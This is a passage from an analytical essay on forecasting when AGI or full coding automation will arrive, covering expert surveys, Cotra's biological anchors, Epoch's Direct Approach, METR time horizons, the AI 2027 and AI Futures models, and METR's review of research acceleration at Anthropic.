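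An earlier LEAP question caused a more basic problem. The institute described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked panelists what share of the panel would eventually say that each one was closest to the truth. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. On average, panelists predicted that 23% of the panel would choose this scenario. The institute reported this predicted share as a 23% chance that experts gave to rapid progress.

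The share of the panel that an expert expects to call progress rapid can differ from the probability that the expert gives to rapid progress. One expert might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that every panelist will call it rapid, and otherwise expect none of them to. Both would answer 23%, although the first gives rapid progress no chance.

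After criticism on the EA Forum, particularly from a user called titotal, the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post about the panel. Both now describe 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. But the original version had spread. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), for example, told blog readers that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance" of that scenario.

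The AGI question from 2026 also depends on what panelists will think, but it avoids this flaw because the institute asked how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree. That will either happen or not, so the 80% is an ordinary probability. It could still be too low as a forecast of the technology itself, because the panel might argue for years about whether a system qualifies.

### What the companies' leaders expect

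People who run AI companies give much earlier dates. The LEAP report contrasted its panel with industry leaders who predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, according to Wladawsky-Berger. The most recent statements from the founders of DeepMind, now part of Google, are in the same range. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis expected AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. In November Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to the news site Digg. Minimal AGI is a lower bar than most definitions of AGI.

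Leaders like these have seen models that outsiders haven't, and they know what their companies plan to build next. But they also have reasons to name early dates, which help attract investors and staff. They were probably more optimistic than their colleagues to begin with, because someone who thought AGI was a century away would be unlikely to found a company to build it. 80,000 Hours expects progress to be slower than they predict, but "maybe only by a few years".

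The same difficulty applies to their employees. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Anthropic staff and American adults, found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

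Better information probably explains part of this gap. Anthropic's staff work with AI all day, and they were more than twice as likely as other people who use AI at work to say that it cuts the time a task takes by at least three quarters. But they also chose to join an AI company and stand to gain if it succeeds. The survey can't separate what they have learned from what they already believed or hope is true.

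Surveys of people who work on AI safety have a similar bias, though not from the same financial motive. In February 2026, 59 participants in the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in reducing existential risk, agreed to publish their answers to a survey that covered AGI timelines. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to make a career of preventing its dangers, so a group like this would tend to give early dates even if its members knew no more than other researchers.

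Asking a wider range of AI researchers, including academics, can reduce this kind of selection. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 researchers for a report in March 2025. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

This figure comes from a question about a method, not a date, though people often cite it as evidence that AGI is far away. A researcher could doubt that larger versions of 2025's models would be enough and still expect someone to find the missing idea by 2030. Academics may also have their own bias, since many have spent their careers on approaches that the companies have abandoned.

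### Is AI expertise forecasting expertise?

A broad survey can also be unrepresentative if only certain people reply. Grace and colleagues got answers from 15% of the researchers they contacted in 2023. That is fairly normal, since surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically get about 10%. They also found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but people with strong views about AGI may still have been more likely to reply than others in the same group.

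The larger doubt is whether AI researchers know when AGI will arrive. Grace and colleagues point out that specialists in other fields have often forecast poorly, and that their own respondents have no known skill at forecasting in general. A researcher may understand why a model fails at a task today, but the arrival of AGI also depends on things like investment, chip supply and politics, which machine learning researchers have no special advantage in predicting.

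Knowledge of AI does not easily explain some of the patterns in the answers. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Researchers also seem unaware of how much they disagree. Only 10% thought that their HLMI date differed "a lot" from a typical researcher's, and 44% thought "not much".

The large effect of question wording is another reason to be cautious about these forecasts. In a related study that Grace and colleagues describe, college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when they were first shown the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they are trained to work with numbers, but they still put HLMI 34 years away when asked for probabilities, compared with 17 when asked for years.

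The average of many poor guesses can be quite accurate when people make different mistakes, which then cancel out. This is the usual defence of such surveys, but AI researchers read the same papers and try the same new models, so many of their mistakes are probably shared. The 13-year jump between 2022 and 2023 is consistent with this. Nearly 3,000 people could all have been too impressed by the same chatbot, or too slow to take earlier ones seriously, and a larger sample would not correct either mistake.

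Superforecasters offer a partial check on the experts' forecasts, because they have the general forecasting skill that AI researchers may lack. In the LEAP survey, their median date was within three years of the experts'. They also moved closer to the experts on how large AI's impact is likely to be. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters' average rating for AI in 2040 on Silver's ten-point scale rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

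Agreement between superforecasters and AI experts on a date around 2050 is weaker evidence than two independent forecasts would be. Superforecasters can read what AI experts publish, and they earned their records mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a few years. Nobody has a track record of predicting technologies decades ahead, and short-term results don't yet show whom to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast that year's progress about as well as people who expected it later.

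## Estimating the computation AGI would need

Unlike most survey respondents, some forecasters show every step they took to reach a date. They start from the amount of computation used to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took roughly 10²³ FLOP.

Forecasts of AGI based on computation are older than modern AI. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI by 2010, based on the number of operations the brain performs each second, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same reasoning in about 2000 and predicted the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). These early forecasts were based on the computation needed to run a mind, while later ones are based on the far larger amount needed to train one.

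### Where the lines cross

The forecaster guesses how much computation would be enough to train AGI, projects how much a developer could afford each year, and looks for the first year t in which the second number exceeds the first:

A(t) × I(t) × F(t) > T

T is the computation AGI would need with the algorithms of the starting year. I(t) is the money a developer would spend on the largest training run, and F(t) is the number of FLOP one dollar buys. A(t) is the gain from better algorithms, so if A(t) is 8, each FLOP achieves as much as eight did at the start. Effective compute is the product of I(t), F(t) and A(t).

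In this invented example, AGI requires 10³³ FLOP. Each year, spending doubles, a dollar buys 25% more FLOP, and algorithms become twice as efficient, so effective compute grows fivefold (2 × 1.25 × 2).

| Year | Largest training run | FLOP per dollar | Gain from algorithms | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1 billion | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 2029 | $8 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | 8 | 1.3 × 10²⁹ |
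| 2032 | $64 billion | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 64 | 1.6 × 10³¹ |
| 2035 | $512 billion | 7.5 × 10¹⁸ | 512 | 2.0 × 10³³ |

In this projection, effective compute reaches the estimated requirement for AGI in 2035. It has to grow a millionfold, which takes log(1,000,000) / log(5) = 8.6 years at fivefold growth per year. The growth would take six years if algorithms improved fourfold each year instead of twofold, or 12.9 years if AGI required a thousand times more computation. If nobody would pay more than $64 billion for one training run, growth would slow after 2032, delaying the 2035 date by about two years.

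Nobody knows T, so forecasters give it a probability distribution. The chance that AGI is affordable by 2032 is then the chance that T is below 1.6 × 10³¹.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), produced the best-known forecast of this kind, which she posted online as a *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). It concerned "transformative AI", meaning a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation it took to "train" the brain. That question has several reasonable answers, which she called biological anchors. These are the medians and weights, as Epoch AI summarises them:

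| Anchor | What training would have to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
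| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

The neural network anchors have most of the weight. They are based on a model that does about as much computation as a brain while taking in the same amount of data. Scaling laws, the measured relationships between a network's size, training data and performance, then give an estimate of how many examples the model must learn from. The computation needed for each example depends on the "horizon", or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but could be months for learning to run a research project. Cotra considered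 the horizon the largest source of uncertainty.

Cotra projected what developers could afford by assuming that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, that algorithms would become twice as efficient every two to three years, and that spending would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Together, these rates make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year. Cotra estimated an 8% chance that enough computation would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

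Cotra thought that the model overstated the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, because developers would need data, testing and regulatory approval as well as affordable computation. It probably understated the chance late in the century, when researchers might have found an entirely different method.

Two years later, Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved the median to 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The main reason was that she now thought AI would only need to be able to do most AI research, because it could then quickly develop the remaining capabilities. This also made short horizons more plausible, since feedback on code comes quickly. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

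### Epoch's Direct Approach

In 2023, Epoch AI tried to estimate T without any biology. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* starts from a scaling law for language models:

L = E + 306 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because human writing is partly unpredictable. As N and D grow, the other two terms shrink towards zero and the model's writing becomes harder to tell from a person's.

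Epoch asked how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a human's. If a whole scientific paper isn't enough, the model can presumably do a scientist's written work. Epoch's staff put the threshold for transformative AI between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, compared with about 5,600 in a typical paper. They also guessed that human judges need about 53 times as much text as an ideal statistical judge, so a model that fools a person for 20,000 tokens would fool the ideal judge for only about 380. The ideal judge's figure determines how close the model's loss L must be to the irreducible loss E, and therefore the model size N, the amount of training data D and the computation needed.

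Epoch calls the result a "soft upper bound" because there may be ways to automate research that need less computation than imitating scientists word by word. The model therefore shifts the distribution for T downwards. It also rules out some low values, because training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP hadn't produced transformative AI.

With its default inputs, the model gave a median of 2036. Epoch later raised the model's growth rates for spending and algorithms, and the published median is now 2029, with a 10th percentile of 2025 and a 90th percentile of 2084. Epoch says these results show what current trends imply and are not its staff's overall view. The method depends on judgment more than its name suggests, because both the threshold and the factor of 53 came from internal polls. The scaling law also describes models trained on internet text, not on scientific work.

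### What the tournament forecasters changed

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters, answered questions about the cost of computation, spending on AI training and the efficiency of algorithms. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) and two companion posts used the answers as independent inputs to Cotra's model and Epoch's, leaving the required computation unchanged.

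Hadshar found these results for the Direct Approach. The ranges are only roughly comparable, because Epoch gave 80% intervals and the tournament's are closer to 90%.

| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Other experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
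| Yearly gain from algorithms | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Median arrival | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |

In Cotra's model, the superforecasters' inputs reduced the chance of transformative AI by 2050 from 46% to 20% and moved the median arrival date to about 2080. Slower growth in spending made the largest difference, closely followed by slower algorithmic progress.

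Even with the superforecasters' own inputs, the Direct Approach gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, whereas the superforecasters gave 3.8% when asked directly. Some of this gap comes from different definitions, since the direct question required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year, while the model requires only that someone can afford the training run. But most superforecasters probably also doubted that enough computation would lead to transformative AI.

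The superforecasters' inputs soon looked wrong. They expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, less than Epoch thought developers were already spending in 2023. One team had argued that costs seemed stuck at around $10 million, and another that the days of "easy money" might be over. Hadshar noted in 2023 that some of the tournament's forecasts were already inaccurate, although they were two years newer than Cotra's. The question about algorithms also fit the models poorly because it covered image recognition, where some participants thought researchers had lost interest in efficiency.

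### Which inputs were wrong?

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) compares Cotra's inputs with Epoch's later measurements. Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close. Her large mistake was about algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. They have instead improved by about 200% a year, tripling in efficiency annually. Over ten years, algorithms would become 14 times as efficient at the 30% rate and 59,000 times as efficient at the 200% rate.

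Cotra said she spent less time on the rate of algorithmic progress than on any other input. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate because a general system seemed harder to improve than one with a clear benchmark. Actual progress was much faster than even the 68% figure, so her adjustment made the forecast worse. Alexander's explanation is that image recognition at the 2012 level was an easy task with little left to gain, while the most advanced systems had much more room to improve.

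Alexander puts the growth of effective compute at 10.7-fold a year, compared with a forecast of 3.6-fold. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, gives about 12-fold, compared with about 2.5-fold in Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model. By either estimate, developers gained in one year roughly what forecasters had expected to take two or three.

Alexander is too generous in concluding that with the right growth rates, the method would have given a date of about 2030, in line with current opinion. Crox found that the new growth rates alone moved Davidson's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To get an average of 2030 across three scenarios, Crox also cut the required computation in the central scenario from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. That cut was based on a guess that the AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which Crox admits is hard to ground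 in data. T, which the anchors were meant to supply, therefore still needed a large correction. Agreement with current opinion is also a weak test, since current opinion may be wrong.

Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety lab Apollo Research, on another flaw. Cotra gave T a wide distribution but entered the growth rates as single numbers, so the results looked more certain than they were. Using a range for algorithmic progress would have put more probability on early dates.

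### Do brains say anything about machines?

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the anchors entirely, arguing that people can't get good numbers out of a process they don't understand. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) takes up this argument. Averaging estimates helps if each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but the anchors are different accounts of what AGI requires, and all of them could be wrong. The evolution anchor seems especially arbitrary, because more than 90% of its computation took place in nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems had little to do with how humans evolved. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a review of an early draft, also criticises the way Cotra mixed the anchors.

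Alexander replies that the extremes cancel out, and that keeping only the estimate based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. This answers the objection about worms, but it doesn't show that the brain is a good guide. David Schneider-Joseph, one of Alexander's readers, found a problem with the brain comparison too, which *Open Thread 422* (2026) describes. Cotra assumed that AI would be about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly based on how other machines compare with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. These comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, but T is supposed to depend on the algorithms of 2020.

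In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, offers the more modest defence that the anchors only set limits. If evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error with 10⁴¹ FLOP, engineers with the same amount should be able to do it too. Even this limit is uncertain, because animals evolved in a real environment, and a developer would have to use additional computation to simulate one. A commenter on *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* replied that this hardly matters, since nobody will get anywhere near 10⁴¹ FLOP.

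The anchors' medians span 13 orders of magnitude, from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor. Compute would cross that range in about 33 years at Cotra's 2.5-fold annual growth, and in less than 13 at 10.7-fold. Developers may already have passed the lifetime anchor, though AI has not yet transformed the world as the Industrial Revolution did. Crox estimated that the best models of late 2024 had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. Two more years at 10.7-fold growth would bring this to about 10²⁹, ten times the lifetime anchor's median.

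Fast growth in computation can't continue indefinitely, though. Crox expects energy supply to become a serious constraint at about 10²⁹ physical FLOP, not counting gains from better algorithms, and chip production and data at about 10³⁰. Training GPT-4 took about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. From around 2030, each leading company would also have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to keep to the trend. If AGI requires much more computation than these limits allow, most of the remaining progress will have to come from algorithms, and the wait could be long. This is why such forecasts can have an early median and still leave a substantial chance that AGI arrives after 2080.

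Data could run out before computation does. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update noted that the median transformative model would need about 22 trillion data points, while one estimate put all publicly available text at 3.2 trillion tokens. Results from DeepMind that year also implied that large models need more data than Cotra had assumed. Defenders of her framework answer that someone who thinks data is the constraint can raise T and replace the trend in algorithms with one for data collection. They are right, but this change gives up the method's main advantage, which is that computation has well-measured trends.

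A further difficulty is that training is no longer the only way to improve models with more computation. Since 2024, developers have also let them reason for longer before they answer. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that this explains much of the recent progress, since GPT-5 probably took no more than about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander thinks the change is too small to matter when the requirement is so many orders of magnitude away. It matters more if AGI is only a few years off, because the crossing condition counts only training computation. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the original AI Futures Model also used a required level of effective compute, but based it on METR's measurements of time horizons on coding tasks instead of on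 the brain.

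## Extrapolating measured AI progress

A forecaster who distrusts comparisons with the brain can measure how fast AI is improving and extend the trend. Most test scores are poorly suited to this because they can't exceed 100%. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, has no upper limit because tasks can always be longer. Several forecasts of coding automation start from it.

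### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks several times. The model usually succeeds less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to this pattern:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, and b measures how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because the formula gives 50% when t equals h. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model has a 25% chance of completing a 36-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 3-hour one, so its 80% time horizon is 3 hours. These task lengths are how long a person would take, and the model might take only minutes on either task.

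The newsletter Understanding AI lists some of METR's time horizon estimates. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds, and GPT-4 had one of 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

In March 2025 METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or 3.3-fold growth per year. The trend has since looked faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR revised its tasks and method in January 2026 and got a doubling time of 4.3 months for models released since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about that revision, gives about 3.5 months for the most recent models, or roughly tenfold growth per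 year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures of AI capability to test whether a few years of fast progress reflected a real acceleration or a coincidence. Epoch fitted straight lines and upward-bending curves to part of the data and checked which best predicted the rest. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

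The latest horizons are the least certain, because METR measures a horizon by finding where a model starts to fail, and it has few tasks that are too long for the best models. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* acknowledges that the error ranges are widening, but argues that the slope matters more than whether a model's true horizon is 12 or 16 hours. This is only partly right, because the slope depends on the latest horizons. Between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 18-fold in 14 months, a doubling every 3.4 months. If the true horizon for Opus 4.6 were 6 hours, the doubling time would be 4.4 months, and ten more doublings would take 44 months instead of 34.

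The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies. The same model's horizon could therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60 between these two kinds of task, which is almost two years of progress at one doubling every four months.

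### How long is long enough?

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide what horizon would count as full automation. Suppose a model has an 80% time horizon of two hours, horizons double every four months, and a company could automate all of its coding with a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon must grow a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings, or 40 months.

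Requiring a horizon of three working years would add only six months, and requiring a century would add 27 months. Exponential growth makes the date fairly insensitive to this choice, as long as some finite horizon is enough. But the AI Futures Project admits that this is unclear. A model might complete very long, well-specified tasks and still be unable to replace staff who decide what to build.

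The forecaster must also decide whether the trend will stay exponential. The AI Futures Project argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, at which point its time horizon will be infinite. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so growth must become superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

In the example above, suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The first takes 4 months, the second 3.6 and the third 3.24. Ten doublings then take 26 months instead of 40, and infinitely many take 4 / 0.1 = 40 months, so this curve reaches infinity on the date when the exponential curve reaches one working year.

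The argument for an eventual bend seems sound, but it doesn't show when the bend will begin or whether it will come before coding is automated. The trend could also bend downwards if companies run short of chips, energy or investors. Past horizons don't settle whether the trend is bending, because a gradual bend looks much like a straight line over a few years of noisy data.

### *AI 2027* and its critics

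In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its dates were based on a model that forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a milestone slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder (AC). The model had two versions, which gave medians in 2027 and 2028 with typical inputs. One extended METR's trend, allowing a substantial chance that growth would be superexponential. The other estimated when AI would master a set of research engineering tests, then added time for the gaps between those tests and real work.

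Titotal, the EA Forum user who also criticised the LEAP report, published a long critique that June, aimed mainly at the superexponential curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the curve reaches infinity after ten times the length of the first doubling, wherever it starts. Changing the present horizon from one hour to one second would not change that date. A forecast built on such a curve therefore depends very little on what today's AI can do, even though that is supposed to be its evidence. Titotal also thought that the exponential version had not been justified and that the forecast left out important variables.

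*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejected most of the criticism but accepted that the model had "a few outright errors". It calculated that, with Lifland's inputs, fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median of the time horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. It added that the corrected model still left a significant chance of an early date, and argued that the alternative to modelling is "vibes".

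That is a reasonable defence of building models, but the correction nearly doubled the wait, from 28 months after publication to 55, with no new evidence about AI.

### The AI Futures Model

The group's replacement, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, still starts from METR's trend and a guess about the horizon an AC would need. It then simulates the research that produces the trend. In the simulation, computation and staff grow at rates that can slow down, and AI speeds up the research as it improves. The model runs many times, each time drawing its inputs from ranges a forecaster has chosen, and the results form a probability distribution.

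The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, mainly because it included a smaller speed-up from AI that can automate only part of the research. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that this modelling change had affected its views more than the new evidence had, and described many of the inputs as intuitive guesses. Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030, which Lifland moved to mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

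The forecast dates soon moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) adopted METR's revised measurements and added new models. Kokotajlo cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that an AC would need from three years to one, citing "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6".

Measurements support the shorter doubling time, but the lower requirement, which moves the date about six months earlier at Kokotajlo's new rate, is based on an impression. That impression may be sound, since people who use a model every day can learn things about it that a test misses. But a model turning out to be good is no reason to lower the horizon needed for an AC, unless the forecaster has also learned something about what the job requires.

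| Published | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The August forecasts differ much more in their 90% dates than in their medians. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an AC by April 2030, Lifland by October 2070, and Brendan Halstead, the third author, by January 2050. Halstead's median was January 2029.

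### Extrapolating uplift

By August the authors had come to prefer the trend in coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at an AI company. They gave it the most weight in their forecasts because they found it easier to say what uplift an AC would provide than what time horizon it would have.

An uplift of 1x means that AI doesn't help at all, so the quantity that grows from nothing is uplift minus 1. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central inputs were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x when an AC arrives. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19:

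number of doublings = log₂(19 / 1) = 4.25

waiting time = 4.25 × 5 months = 21 months

This puts the arrival of an AC in May 2028, counting from mid-August 2026. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, the wait is 15 months, until November 2027. If it is 8 months, the wait is 34 months, until June 2029.

The present uplift matters just as much, and estimates of it vary widely. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR considers this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff's estimates averaged 4x in an April 2026 survey. The table shows when an AC would arrive for three values of present uplift, keeping the 20x target.

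| Present uplift | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | July 2028 | May 2029 | January 2031 |
| 2x | November 2027 | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| 4x | May 2027 | September 2027 | May 2028 |

The choice of target uplift affects the forecast less. The full AI Futures Model gives 32x as the typical uplift at AC, and using that instead of 20x would delay Kokotajlo's date by three and a half months. The target was set at 20x because the full model does not account for the possibility that AI completes coding tasks less efficiently than people do.

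The doubling time comes mostly from self-reports by Anthropic's employees, who put their uplift at 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, seven months later, at 4x for Claude Mythos Preview. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. This estimate was lengthened to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both thought growth was slower.

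People are likely to overestimate how much a tool helps them, but the authors argue that this needn't affect the doubling time. If employees always report twice the true value of uplift minus 1, the error cancels when one survey is divided by the other. This argument requires the surveys to be alike, and according to a footnote from the AI Futures Project, they differed. The 1.25x was the median among people selected from the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x was a geometric mean, a kind of average that very high answers can raise. Some of the apparent growth may therefore come from the change of sample and statistic.

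METR is also sceptical of surveys like these. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected to a staff survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and noted that it had found such self-reports hard to calibrate in its own research.

### When several methods agree

The August update also used a third trend, the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of dozens of AI tests into one score. The update extended this relationship to the estimated revenue of a company when it first built an AC, and assumed that growth would slow from its recent rate.

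With Kokotajlo's inputs, time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for an AC. A simpler check also gave a similar date. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later estimated that events were moving at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which would put an AC in mid-2027. Kokotajlo said the agreement made him slightly more confident because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results.

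The agreement between the three dates deserves some weight, because the trends measure different things and could have led to very different dates. But plausible inputs to the uplift method alone give dates from 2027 to 2031. When inputs are that uncertain, a likely reason for the agreement is that one person's general expectation influenced all three estimates. Someone who expects an AC in about 2028 will tend to find a five-month doubling time reasonable and an eight-month one slow. The authors say that they may have been "subconsciously biased", and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing inputs for it.

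In a fairer test, different people would choose the inputs for each method without knowing the others' choices. The methods would still share assumptions about how quickly computation and algorithms improve, because all three feed into the same larger model. Three months later, that model failed to predict an important measurement.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computation, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

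METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that scores went from rising about 15 points a year to about 29. METR estimated that they were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

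When METR included models from all developers, the increase was only 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Or its models might be less specialised for tests than its competitors', which would make its scores a better guide to real ability. METR also noted that Anthropic's models were approaching the maximum scores on many of the tests.

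Models that Anthropic had not released account for part of the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the usual rate of progress, but that this explanation is hard to believe once the internal models are included.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but readers can't see the evidence for this. The terms of the study allowed Anthropic to remove any information that wasn't already public, and the report states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates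 of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could speed up other developers.

This is a plausible reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press), so it had something to gain from a reputation for rapid progress. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

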